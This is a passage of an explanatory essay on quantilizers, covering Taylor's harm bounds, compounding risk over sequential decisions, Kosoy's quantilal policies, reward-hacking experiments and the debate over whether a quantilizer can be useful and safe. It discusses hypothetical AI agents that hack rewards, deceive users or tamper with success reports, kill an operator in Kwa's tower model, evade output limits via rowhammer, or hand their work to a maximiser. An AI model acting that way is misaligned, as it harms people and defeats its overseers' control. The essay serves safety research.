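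The next step is Taylor's cost argument again. Adding a suitable constant C keeps the loss from going below zero, so it can play the part of a hidden cost. If 1/q is the agent's highest probability ratio, then

average loss on the agent's choices ≤ (B + C)/q − C.

The agent considers every possible true utility function that satisfies this limit and chooses the distribution over plans with the highest worst-case expected utility. Better information about the proxy lowers B, which lets the agent select more strongly.

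The resulting rule is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes cuts off the top of the ranking too, because lowering a plan's utility adds less to the adversary's loss for some plans than for others. Suppose the agent's distribution for a plan's utility is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. A true utility 0.3 below the centre adds 18 to the loss. If the standard deviation is 0.3, the same drop adds only 0.5. The adversary will therefore lower the utilities of plans the agent is unsure about, so the agent avoids them even when their average scores are high. If the limit is on the average absolute error instead, a drop of 0.3 adds the same amount to the error for any two equally common plans, and the best rule is always a quantilizer. Gillen acknowledges that Taylor had already derived q from the proxy's quality in that simpler case.

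This appeals to designers because an agent may learn when to be uncertain more easily than it learns human values. It might only need to become less sure as a situation gets further from its training data. Designers could then give it a narrow task, such as running an experiment or solving a mathematical problem, without listing every terrible outcome. Gillen hoped to use agents like this to help with alignment research, but has since said that most of these writings, from before mid-2023, don't represent Gillen's current views on how difficult alignment is.

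The proposal depends on B, which has the same weakness as k. A test on ordinary plans can easily miss a rare plan that the agent confidently misjudges. Adding a margin for sampling error doesn't solve this unless the loss has a known maximum, and the loss has no maximum if the agent can be arbitrarily confident. Limits derived from theory instead of tests can be very loose. Gillen cites a limit of about 16 per cent on the error rate of a handwritten-digit classifier whose true rate is estimated at 1.8 per cent. In the toy examples, Gillen made up a limit more than ten times the actual loss.

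Putting utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 also assumes that there is a worst and a best possible outcome. If the crash, with a utility of −900, scores 0 and the best ordinary plan, with a utility of 9, scores 1, then buying an index fund scores about 0.994 and researching companies about 0.997. The agent would need very precise estimates to tell ordinary plans apart.

Gillen's agent also keeps the same beliefs about utility throughout its deployment. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* had left open whether a quantilizing agent could adapt its threshold as it interacted with its environment. Because its beliefs are fixed, Gillen's agent can't become certain of a wrong goal, but it also can't become more useful as people correct it.

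Readers of Gillen's post objected that people will always be tempted to let the agent optimise a little more, because each step does little extra damage, and that they may notice they have gone too far only when it is too late. Gillen agreed, but thought people would be slightly less tempted to change q if it were calculated rather than set by hand. That seems a small advantage, since anyone who wants a more powerful agent can adopt a more optimistic estimate of B.

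Another reader pointed out that almost any sensible way of restraining an optimiser is the best response to some adversary. A proof that a rule is optimal is therefore a reason to use it only if the adversary resembles the errors designers face. Gillen agreed but replied that the limit in the proposal has an intuitive meaning and can be measured rather than guessed.

Liu and colleagues had more trouble with measurement. Their adversary must respect a correlation r between the proxy and the true reward, and they report that there is no principled way to find the best r. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for a traffic simulation to 0.9 for a simulation of blood-glucose control. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also uses a chi-squared penalty, but applies it when sampling from a model that is already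 trained.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version of their agent that assumed the true reward was a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in the traffic simulation. This version did best against adversaries who could choose only rewards of that kind. Its performance fell when adversaries could also use features that were missing from training, while the version without the assumption lost very little.

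## Sequences of decisions

A quantilizer that trades stocks every morning could quantilize once, over plans for the whole year, or it could quantilize afresh each day. Taylor's bound applies to the year as a whole only in the first case.

### Two games

Taylor illustrated the difference in 2015 with two separate games. In each, the player names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. Under the base distribution γ, both numbers are uniformly random, and q is 12.5 per cent.

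An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers that are each at least 0.875. An agent that quantilizes over pairs only needs a total of at least 1.5, so it might name 0.55 and 0.97.

Suppose a pair does harm only if both numbers are at least 0.875. γ produces such a pair one time in 64. The agent that treats the games separately produces one every time, so its expected harm is 64 times that of γ. The agent that chooses among pairs produces such a pair one time in eight, so its expected harm is 8 times that of γ, which is the usual limit of 1/q.

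Separate choices give a higher average total, 1.875, compared with about 1.667 for choosing among pairs and 1 for γ. But designers who could accept 64 times the harm would do slightly better by choosing among pairs with q = 1/64, which gives about 1.882. Taylor's optimality theorem implies this, since making separate choices is also a rule with a highest probability ratio of 64.

With n separate choices, the limit becomes (1/q)ⁿ. Twenty choices at q = 0.5 allow a factor of 1,048,576, while one choice of the whole sequence allows a factor of 2. If people working through the same 20 steps cause a catastrophe once in a million attempts, the step-by-step limit on its probability is above 1 and gives no protection. To keep the factor down to 10, the agent would need a q of about 0.89 at each step, so it could discard only the worst 11 per cent of actions. The limit multiplies in the same way when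 a model is trained in repeated rounds.

A harmful sequence becomes more likely by the full factor only if the agent favours every action in it. A disaster that depends on one bad action among 19 harmless ones becomes at most twice as likely. The danger lies in harm that builds up through many similar choices.

### When costs add up

Step-by-step quantilizing is much safer if the cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of its steps. Taylor assumes that the games are independent, so the expected cost of each quantilized choice is at most 1/q times that of a choice by γ. The expected total cost of n quantilized choices is therefore also at most 1/q times γ's total, whatever n is.

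If an agent picks one of the five plans A to E on each of 250 mornings, and E has a hidden harm of 100, the imitator does 250 units of harm on average and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 does 500. Total true utility is 630 for the imitator and 760 for the quantilizer, so quantilizing every morning is still worthwhile.

This assumes that one morning's crash doesn't make the next one worse, but the harm often depends on how the choices combine. Suppose a trader borrows one more unit of money on one morning in ten and pays everything back on the others. It takes five mornings of borrowing in a row to owe five units, so the trader is that deep in debt on one morning in 100,000. If borrowing scores higher on the proxy, an agent that quantilizes each morning at q = 0.5 borrows on one morning in five. It is five units in debt on about one morning in 3,000, which is 32 times as often, although no single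 action is more than twice as likely as before.

Taylor's own counterexample is more extreme. A trading AI buys or sells one Google share every minute, and γ gives each option a probability of 50 per cent. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades spell out the source code of a hostile AI, running the file releases that AI.

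No trade in that sequence is more than twice as likely as under γ, but random trading would produce the whole sequence with a probability of only 1 in 2 to the power of a million. Someone could conclude from the limit on each trade that the sequence is at most twice as costly as random trading, but only by assuming that costs add up.

Taylor notes that independent quantilizing would not lead to this outcome, because an agent that ranks each trade by that trade's profit alone has no reason to write a program. This argument depends on the agent ignoring the later effects of each trade. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranked each trade by expected utility over the whole future would always take the better of two equally likely options. It would then be a maximiser, and would write the program if doing so raised its long-run proxy score.

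Taylor thought that quantilizing independent decisions was usually safe, and asked for a condition on costs that would allow it while ruling out the hidden program. A reader of Gillen's proposal for soft optimisation later raised a similar difficulty. Splitting a policy into parts avoids the problem if the parts are independent, but few policies may split that exactly.

### The price of choosing whole plans

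Choosing the whole sequence at once restores the original bound but requires much more sampling. A step-by-step agent with q = 0.5 can draw only two actions per step, or 40 over 20 steps. An agent that selects equally strongly among whole sequences must draw at least 1,048,576 complete plans, containing about 21 million actions.

The agent also has to predict how each plan would turn out before it takes the first step. A useful plan has to be a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise. A list of actions isn't enough because markets move and people reply. Carey's experiments compromised by selecting among whole recorded performances and then training a network that chose one action at a time.

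The bound also depends on the harm that γ would do over the whole period. If people cause a catastrophe once in a million decisions, about 0.1 per cent of projects with 1,000 decisions will include one. A 0.1-quantilizer over whole projects could raise that to 1 per cent. This is far better than multiplying the limit by ten at every step, but long projects are still riskier than short ones.

### Limiting where the agent goes

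In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy found a way to use some of the structure of a long task without treating its steps as unrelated. She used a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting over time. The world is always in one of several states, such as a level of debt. The agent picks an action, which together with the current state determines the probability of each possible next state. Each state has a known reward.

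Kosoy adds an unknown, non-negative penalty to each state. The designers know only that the penalty averages at most k under a trusted reference policy, such as a person's usual behaviour. An adversary then chooses the penalties that hurt the agent most. Kosoy calls a policy "quantilal" if it has the best guaranteed result against this adversary.

The guarantee depends on how often the agent visits each state. Where the agent's discount rate makes later rewards count for less, later visits count for less too. The adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state whose visits the agent has increased by the largest factor, R. The guaranteed value is therefore

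average reward − k × R.

This is Taylor's E[U] − k/q, with R in place of 1/q. If the agent could freely choose how often it visits each state, the best choice would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. But it has to pass through some states to reach others, so there is no simple "top fraction" to sample from.

The debt example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a morning's reward equals the number of units owed, up to five, and k is 0.01. For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, the results are as follows.

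| Policy | Average reward | Highest visit ratio R | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the trader | 0.11 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Borrow twice as often at every level | 0.25 | 32 | −0.07 |
| Borrow every morning up to two units, then copy the trader | 1.08 | 35.7 | 0.72 |

The last policy is quantilal. It makes the first two acts of borrowing ten times as likely as the trader does, which a step-by-step cap of 2 would forbid. After that, it is no more likely to borrow than the trader is. It reaches the worst debts about as often as the second policy does but earns more than four times as much. Limiting individual actions was wasteful here because the limit applied regardless of where they led.

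Kosoy proved that a quantilal policy never has to depend on how the current state was reached, though it may have to depend on the time. With geometric discounting, where each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, it doesn't have to depend on the time either. Unlike a maximiser in the same setting, a quantilal policy may have to choose at random.

Computing a quantilizing policy is also feasible. Kosoy's algorithm first uses linear programming, a method for optimising under linear constraints, to find the best guaranteed value. It then fixes the policy's probabilities one state and action at a time, checking how far each can rise before that value falls. The running time is polynomial, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description. Kosoy concluded that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation. A companion post discusses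 computing the policy exactly.

These results need a finite set of states that the agent can observe, known rewards and transition probabilities, and penalties that add up over the states visited. The penalties can still depend on some history, because a state can include it. If the state includes the contents of the file in Taylor's trading example, the designers' penalty can apply to the finished program, and the limit on visits then protects against it. But the file has 2 to the power of a million possible contents, and an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states can't handle that many. The designers therefore still have to guess which parts of the history matter, and if they leave the file out, the hostile program and a random string are the same state in the model.

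Kosoy planned to extend the method to environments that the agent must learn about, including ones with traps from which it can't recover. The agent might avoid these traps if the reference policy rarely fell into them. Kosoy also planned to cover hidden states, continuous ranges of states, and a reference policy learned from an advisor during the task.

### Experiments with limits on visits

Later work on reward hacking, where an agent raises its measured reward in ways its designers didn't want, also distinguishes actions from states. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties for changing a base policy's action probabilities with penalties for changing how often it visits each state. Agents trained without a penalty hacked the reward in all five environments. In two of them, glucose monitoring and pandemic control, penalising changes in actions never improved true reward above the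 base policy's. This fits the debt example, where small changes to actions greatly changed how often states were visited.

The paper acknowledges that penalties on visits are harder to apply. A policy gives the probability of an action directly, but estimating visits requires running the policy. Liu and colleagues count visits when states and actions are discrete. Otherwise, they train a second network, called a discriminator, and estimate the ratio of visit frequencies from its output. Such estimates have the least data for states that the base policy almost never reaches, which are the states that matter most to a quantilizer's bound.

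*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a less encouraging test. For each of four small gridworlds, the researchers trained a safe starting policy, a policy that maximised the flawed reward, and one that maximised the true reward. They checked whether any strength of visit penalty would rank the true-reward policy above the other two. With a chi-squared penalty and one type of policy, they found such a strength for all ten training runs in one gridworld and for none in the other three. With another type of policy, they found one for 60, 40, 30 and 0 per cent of runs in the four gridworlds.

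A penalty on distance from the starting policy could fail at every strength. Suppose a real improvement raises measured reward by 2 and moves the policy a distance of 4, while a hack raises it by 10 and moves the policy a distance of 5. The improvement is worth making only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 0.5, but the hack scores higher than the improvement until the penalty exceeds 8.

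Neither study tested quantilal policies. Their penalties depend on an average over all visits, whereas Kosoy's penalty depends on the largest ratio. The gridworld result is still a reason not to expect too much from any limit of this kind, since a limit on visits can't help when useful states are about as unusual as harmful ones.

### Choosing a destination at random

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* had already applied randomisation to states in 2017. Its quantilising agent picks a random state among those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there. Because the agent makes only one real choice, its risk doesn't compound over time.

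Everitt and colleagues measure success by regret, the average reward per step that an agent loses compared with one that knows the true rewards. Rewards run from 0 to 1. At most a fraction f of states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward may be false. The main bound also requires that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common: for any δ, at most a fraction δ of states have a true reward below δ.

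At least a fraction 1 − δ of states should then qualify, so the agent lands on a corrupt one with a probability of at most f/(1 − δ). Otherwise it gets at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √f, which gives

regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √f)².

If 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. Under the same assumptions, an ordinary reward maximiser can have a regret close to 1, because it may settle on a corrupt state. An agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward can also have a regret close to 1. If it can't tell which states are corrupt, it settles on a state with the most promising observed reward, which may be a corrupt one.

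Adding randomness to individual actions doesn't solve this. In one example, a single action leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher observed reward. An agent that sometimes acts at random will usually end up in the corrupt state because more actions lead there. The quantilising agent chooses between the two states and goes to each half the time.

Few real tasks let an agent collect reward by standing still, so the paper also defines an agent that chooses among policies. Sampling freely from the high-scoring policies could still fail, because hundreds of them might be different routes to the same corrupt state. The agent therefore looks for policies that get their reward from separate groups of states, and favours those with larger groups. Its guarantee becomes weak if it has to spend most of its time travelling between rewarding states. The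 paper presents this agent as a theoretical device, because the agent would have to estimate the value of every policy that depends only on the current state.

The simulations used a grid with 25 states. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, one to four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Q-learning is a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action, and softmax Q-learning chooses more randomly among actions. The table gives average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last row gives the expected reward from choosing evenly among the goal tiles and the corrupt tile.

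| Agent | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The quantilising agents did much better than Q-learning, but their results varied a lot between runs because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays there. The regret bound doesn't apply to these grids because most tiles have a low reward.

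With one goal, all three thresholds admit exactly the same tiles, so the agents should have performed alike, but those with higher thresholds spent far more time on the corrupt tile. The simulated agent probably departed from the definition. The results with two and four goals are close to the calculated values and are better evidence for the rule.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) replaces the assumptions behind the quantilising agent with the assumption that false rewards are "spiky", which roughly means that they stand out from the rewards of nearby states, given some measure of distance between states. This would give an agent a way to identify corrupt states, so it wouldn't have to rely on there being few of them. It wouldn't help with a large region where all the rewards are wrong by a similar amount.

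### Many short choices with a person checking

Kosoy later defended a form of repeated quantilizing as part of a proposal called the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI should not make things worse, in the user's own judgment, than if the user had continued alone. The user keeps reporting how likely the project is to succeed or fail, and when. The AI quantilizes over what to do in the next short period, using the user's behaviour as γ and ranking the options by the chance of success that the user will report at the end of the period. It repeats this each period.

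The AI could raise this number by deceiving the user or tampering with the report. Kosoy counts any such corruption as failure, so the user's estimate of the chance of failing soon also limits the chance of corruption under γ. Suppose the user puts the chance of failing within the next hour at one in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the chance that the AI corrupts the report is at most 1 per cent. If the reported chance of success rises from 30 to 40 per cent, most of that rise is probably real.

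Quantilizing over the whole project wouldn't work here because the user expects to fail 70 per cent of the time, which would make the limit on corruption useless for any q below 0.7. People mostly want help with tasks they would otherwise fail at, but they rarely expect to fail within the next hour.

A reader objected that repeated quantilizing has much worse bounds than a single choice over the whole sequence. A powerful AI that wanted to turn off the stars wouldn't need to take any single unusual action. It could favour ordinary-looking actions that it alone knew would lead to that outcome, including ones that gradually made people more comfortable with the idea.

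Kosoy replied that the AI has no such long-term goal, and that in each short period it optimises only for the user's evaluation at the end. The reader accepted this but remarked that the design relies heavily on those evaluations.

That remaining worry is serious. If the user's forecasts stay accurate, the risks of successive periods add up instead of multiplying. Fifty periods, each with q = 0.1 and a one-in-10,000 chance of failure under γ, would carry a total risk of at most 5 per cent. But each period begins where the last one ended. After dozens of periods, the user may be in a situation that nobody would have reached alone, and may be much worse at judging what could go wrong within the next hour. The AI would then set its limits using a forecast that its earlier choices had made unreliable.

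## Whether a quantilizer can be both useful and safe

The main objection to quantilizers is that they can't be much more capable than a person without becoming unsafe. People want powerful AI for tasks they can't do themselves, such as curing cancer. Plans that succeed at those tasks are extremely rare under a base distribution γ made of human behaviour, so the agent needs an extremely small q to find one. But Taylor's limit on harm is 1/q times the harm of γ, so when q is that small, the limit allows almost any amount of harm.

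When MIRI announced Taylor's paper, it conceded that agents that avoid extraordinary strategies would bring fewer of the benefits of smarter-than-human AI as well as fewer of the risks.

The last step of the argument also has to assume that the highest-scoring plans are harmful, because losing a guarantee of safety doesn't by itself create danger. Demski writes in *Recursive Quantilizers II* that the chance of catastrophe rises exactly in proportion to how much the agent optimises, but this is true only of the upper limit on that chance. If catastrophic plans score no better than other plans, selecting for high scores doesn't make them more likely.

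### Counting selection in bits

A q-quantilizer applies log₂(1/q) bits of selection. The table shows how much this selection improves plan quality, assuming that quality under γ follows a bell curve and the agent can rank plans perfectly.

| q | Bits | Average quality, in standard deviations above γ's mean | Draws needed, and limit on harm as a multiple of γ's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1.75 | 10 |
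| 0.01 | 6.6 | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 3.37 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 19.9 | 4.95 | 1,000,000 |

The first few bits raise quality the most for a given increase in the limit on harm. The first 3.3 bits add 1.75 standard deviations and the next 3.3 add only 0.92, though both multiply the limit by ten. Later bits would help more if quality had a thick tail, so that the average plan chosen became, say, three times as good with every tenfold cut in q. Business ideas and scientific hypotheses probably have thicker tails, so designers working on them would be more tempted to keep lowering q.

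We can count safety in bits too. If γ causes a catastrophe once in a million plans, the designers start with about 20 bits of safety, and each bit of selection uses one up. If only one plan in a billion is good enough for a task, the agent needs about 30 bits of selection to rely on finding one, but the guarantee is gone after 20, so the objection is right to that extent.

A better proxy also lets the agent select more strongly. Since the expected loss is at most k/q, halving the proxy's average error k lets the designers halve q without increasing this limit, which adds one bit of optimization. In a reply to a reader of *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen accepts that the agent will still slightly favour plans that the proxy overrates, but expects the damage to stay constant as the proxy improves and the agent selects more strongly.

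### When a good setting exists

One forum post illustrates the trade-off with diagrams that plot each action's proxy score against its hidden cost. In the promising diagram, most actions have mediocre scores and low costs. A smaller group has higher scores and still has low costs, while a tiny fraction has the highest scores and enormous costs.

Suppose that 1 per cent of plans are good, with a proxy score of 10 and no hidden cost. One plan in 100,000 is disastrous, with a score of 12 and a hidden cost of 1,000. The rest are ordinary, with a score of 2 and no hidden cost.

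| q | Ordinary | Good | Disaster | Mean proxy utility | Mean true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.999% | 1% | 0.001% | 2.08 | 2.07 |
| 0.1 | 89.99% | 10% | 0.01% | 2.80 | 2.70 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 10.00 | 9.00 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 10.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 12.00 | −988 |

At q = 0.1 the agent still picks mostly mediocre plans, and at q = 0.00001 it picks only disastrous ones. A setting in between works well, but the designers could easily miss it, because the failure can be as sudden as Demski and Garrabrant warn. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 slightly raises the proxy score but wipes out nearly all the average true utility, even though 99 runs in 100 still go well.

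Demski and Garrabrant describe a way to set q without watching the scores. The designers choose the expected loss they can accept, r, and set q to k/r, where k is the average error. In this example k is 0.01, so designers who can accept a loss of 1 would set q to 0.01, which is almost exactly the best value. Demski and Garrabrant leave open how to choose r.

In the unpromising diagram, every high-scoring plan has a high cost. If the good plans in the example were ordinary ones instead, lowering q from 1 to 0.01 would cut mean true utility from 1.99 to 1.01, so the agent should imitate γ. Even an accurate proxy could produce this diagram, so the post may be too quick to conclude that the designers have chosen a terrible one. For example, a proxy could measure exactly whether a plan cures cancer, while nearly every plan that cured cancer did terrible damage along the way.

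### Whether ambitious plans are dangerous in themselves

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that plans for very hard tasks are dangerous in themselves, whatever kind of agent produces them. Its example is a plan drawn at random, with shorter plans more likely, from all those that would succeed in inventing fast-running emulations of human brains. It argues that carrying out this plan would very probably kill everyone, because success usually takes knowledge and technology that could do many other dangerous things, and because grabbing resources and removing threats makes success more likely.

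If γ resembled that collection of plans, quantilizing would be hopeless for such tasks, because the best a quantilizer could do is pick at random from the plans that succeed, and most of those would be lethal. But the argument concerns all plans that anyone could write down, and γ might contain only the sort of plan that people come up with. MIRI doubts that imitating people would help, because it expects a system that does so well enough to do such work to be an alien optimiser that is good at imitation.

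Thomas Kwa's *The murderous shortcut* (2024) uses a toy model to show how harmful plans can outnumber safe ones. An agent has N steps to build a tower of N Lego bricks while a human operator stands nearby. Under γ, the agent has a 1/4 chance at each step of placing a normal brick and a 1/4 chance of placing a wobbly one. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it presses a button that kills the operator and also places a normal brick. Otherwise it does nothing. The agent picks at random from the sequences that complete the tower, weighted by their probability under γ. A quantilizer does the same when q equals γ's probability of completing the tower.

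In the mild version of the game, wobbly bricks are harmless, so killing the operator achieves nothing. The chance of murder passes 50 per cent only when the tower reaches about 35 billion billion bricks. In the harsh version, the operator is clumsy and knocks over any tower with a wobbly brick. The agent can use only normal bricks while the operator is alive, but both kinds once the operator is dead, so each extra brick roughly doubles the odds of murder. The chance of murder passes 50 per cent at 65 bricks and 99 per cent by 75. To make a 1,000-brick tower reasonably safe, safety training would have to cut the chance of pressing the button to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ per step.

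Taylor's bound stops being useful long before the tower becomes dangerous. With 28 bricks, the bound on the chance of murder is about 2 per cent, but the actual chance is about one in 93 billion. With 31 bricks, the bound exceeds 100 per cent, while the actual chance is still below one in 10 billion. A quantilizer building a tower of 31 to 50 bricks is therefore quite safe, even though it has no guarantee. The objection's missing premise is false for those towers but true for taller ones.

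The result also depends on γ being very unlikely to produce a tall tower. A plan drawn from γ would complete a 65-brick tower about once in 5 × 10³⁸ attempts, so no agent that works by sampling could ever find one. If γ placed a normal brick 98 per cent of the time and a wobbly one 1 per cent of the time, murder would become more likely than not only at about 4,080 bricks. Kwa's model leaves out human oversight and the way training shapes an AI's choice of plans, and Kwa finds it more interesting than directly concerning. The model still shows that designers should worry most about a harmful act that makes every later step easier.

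### A maximiser with a short output

In 2021 a forum writer criticised quantilizers on different grounds, arguing that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ is practically equivalent to a perfect optimiser whose output is limited to n bits. The argument treats a plan as a string of bits and assumes that a short program can stand for the long plan it generates. This may be possible in the real world, where one short plan is to walk up to a computer, type in a program and attach whatever equipment it needs.

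The first half of the proof sketch shows that a quantilizer does at least as well as the limited optimiser. There are about two million strings of up to 20 bits. Suppose γ gives an eighth of its probability to strings this short and spreads it evenly among them. The best of them then has a probability of about one in 17 million, or 2⁻²⁴. A quantilizer with q = 2⁻²⁴ must therefore choose that plan or one that scores at least as well.

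For the other half, a short program could use a pseudo-random number generator to produce a fixed list of plans, sampled fairly from γ. About one plan in a million on this list belongs to the top millionth, and the chance that none of the first eight million does is about 0.03 per cent. The optimiser can therefore specify such a plan by its position in the list, which takes 23 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the generator and the instruction to carry out the plan. The optimiser's best output must score at least as well as this plan.

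The two agents therefore match to within a fixed number of bits. MIRI had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and was generally dissatisfied with the idea, so the writer concluded that quantilizers were a failure too.

That conclusion doesn't follow so easily, because the equivalence means Taylor's guarantee also applies to the optimiser. If the best short plan has a probability of 2⁻²⁴ under γ, an agent that always chooses it makes it 2²⁴ times as likely, so the agent's expected harm is at most 2²⁴ times that of γ. The equivalence could equally mean that limiting an AI's output is safer than MIRI thought, provided that random short programs are rarely harmful. The fixed number of bits also matters, since ten extra bits change q by a factor of about 1,000.

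Commenters replied that a quantilizer is only safe or clever relative to its base distribution, γ. When one of them asked what γ was, the writer said the argument only required that a plan that takes n bits to specify turn up about once in 2ⁿ draws. A γ based on people is very different, as one commenter illustrated with a humanoid robot that makes coffee. If γ were random motor commands, q would have to be astronomically small for the robot to succeed. But if people steered the robot with a joystick and succeeded about half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 that drew on a model of those people would do better than they did.

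The commenter described this second agent as a human imitator plus a superintelligence that can output only two bits, which serve as the imitator's random seed. Used as a seed, 6.6 bits can pick out the best of about 100 complete plans that people might write, whereas in a standard text encoding they can't specify even one character. The commenter added that the two descriptions suggest different inner workings, which might affect how likely the AI is to get around the limit, for instance by using rowhammer, an attack that changes data in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells.

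### Safer than what?

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn reaches a similar conclusion about a γ that imitates people. A single sample from a model of good people is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in γ. Taking the best of many samples makes both more likely, but each extra bit of optimization takes a lot of computing.

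Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what people would use otherwise. That was the point of the reply to Jermyn that quantilizers need only be safer than systems not built on a generative model. In the example with disguised disasters, the imitator causes a disaster once in 100,000 plans, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 once in 1,000, and the maximiser every time. Switching from the imitator to the quantilizer multiplies the risk by 100 and gains about 7 units of true utility, while switching from the maximiser avoids 99.9 per cent of the disasters. The reply is therefore a good one if someone really would build the maximiser and the quantilizer is useful enough to persuade them not to.

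### Jobs that a modest q can do

Quantilizing looks best when good plans are fairly common and the agent can recognise them before acting. In the coffee example, q = 0.5 is enough for the agent to pick only successful attempts, and the harm is at most twice what the people with the joystick would cause. Carey calls such a group of good and fairly common actions a "sweet spot". *When to use quantilization* leaves it mainly to experiments to show whether any realistic and very important task has one.

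Some tasks that seem to need a tiny q can be split into easier ones. Suppose a project has ten stages, and γ gets each one right once in 16 attempts. γ would complete the whole project about once in a trillion attempts, so an agent choosing among whole projects would need 40 bits of selection. An agent that quantilizes each stage needs only four bits per stage, or 160 draws in total. If each stage has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe under γ, the chance of catastrophe across the whole project is at most 160 in a million, or one in 6,250.

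This works if someone can judge each stage separately and the harm doesn't build up from one stage to the next. Kwa's tower meets both conditions. An agent that quantilizes one brick at a time, and cares only whether that brick leaves the tower standing, gains nothing by killing the operator. Its chance of doing so over 65 bricks is about 3 in 10¹⁸, against about 60 per cent for an agent that chooses whole sequences. But a trader's debts do build up, and some scientific problems may need one unusual idea that nobody can split into ordinary steps.

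Chess is a good test of Kosoy's proposal for repeated short choices. In the discussion of the proposal, someone suggested that the AI could keep finding a few moves that lead to a position the user considers good but would need luck to reach alone. Over a whole game, the AI should play much better than the user, though worse than an engine that simply tries to win. A critic pointed out that computers are now so much better at chess than people that many of the moves both consider best may be ones people like for the wrong reasons. This is harmless in chess, but in a task where plans can have hidden harmful effects, people would be approving plans without understanding what they really do.

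To be useful, a quantilizer must also be possible to build. In a comment on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, a proponent of making AIs risk-averse says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. That description is fair for very small q and for agents that act over long periods, but less so for single decisions with a modest q.

Taylor asked in 2015 how an organisation with access to superintelligent AI could use a conservative agent, such as a quantilizer, to greatly reduce the risk of human extinction, perhaps by shutting down rogue AI projects. The aim was to identify the abilities this would require, so that researchers could check whether a conservative agent could have them. A pessimistic answer is that it would require plans far beyond human ones, because if people were capable of reducing the risk this much, they could do it now.

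That answer leaves out work that people do well only occasionally, or could do only with far more time and staff. Thousands of copies of an agent that always worked at the level of the best 1 per cent of human attempts could do a great deal of research. Pessimists reply that any research powerful enough to matter is dangerous to automate, whatever method the system uses. MIRI says people need a system that samples from a much narrower range of plans, still powerful enough for at least one task that saves the world but far less dangerous. This is close to a description of a good base distribution. MIRI doubts that anyone knows how to build one, partly because new scientific work would take the AI well outside the situations covered by its training and testing.

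## Whether a quantilizer would seek power or build a maximiser

One plan for a hard task is to build another AI and let it do the work. If that AI is a maximiser, it doesn't help much that a quantilizer built it.

### Handing over the job

Critics first raised this problem for satisficers. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily pass its threshold by becoming a maximiser with the same utility function. A maximiser's expected utility is at least as high as that of a satisficer in the same position, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser. Rewriting itself is easier for the satisficer than doing the task directly if the task is complicated and the rewrite is simple.

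A commenter gave the example of Sally, a game show contestant who accepts anything with an expected utility of at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects only 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she rewrote herself as a maximiser before the toss, she would turn down the 9 to get 10, which would raise her expectation to 9 and meet the threshold.

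Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change, but it also has no reason to stay as it is. If Sally could choose a whole strategy before the toss, she would plan to refuse the 9, which is what a maximiser would do anyway.

As MIRI summarises it, Taylor's reply is that maximising may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If plans that hand decisions to a maximiser are very rare under γ, a quantilizer will choose them fairly rarely, however well they score. For example, if one plan in a million under γ does this, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 decisions on average, while a satisficer might choose one every time.

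But an agent only has to hand over once. A quantilizer that made a new decision every minute would make about 10,000 in a week, and the chance that it had handed over by then could be as high as 63 per cent. For a person making the same number of decisions, the chance would be 1 per cent.

Taylor's reply also depends on who supplied γ. Many people build and deploy optimising software for a living, so delegation wouldn't be rare in a γ copied from them. Suppose the human stock trader spends one morning in 50 launching a program that searches for the most profitable trades, and that these plans outscore all the others. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 launches such a program on 20 per cent of mornings, and one with q = 0.02 launches one every morning.

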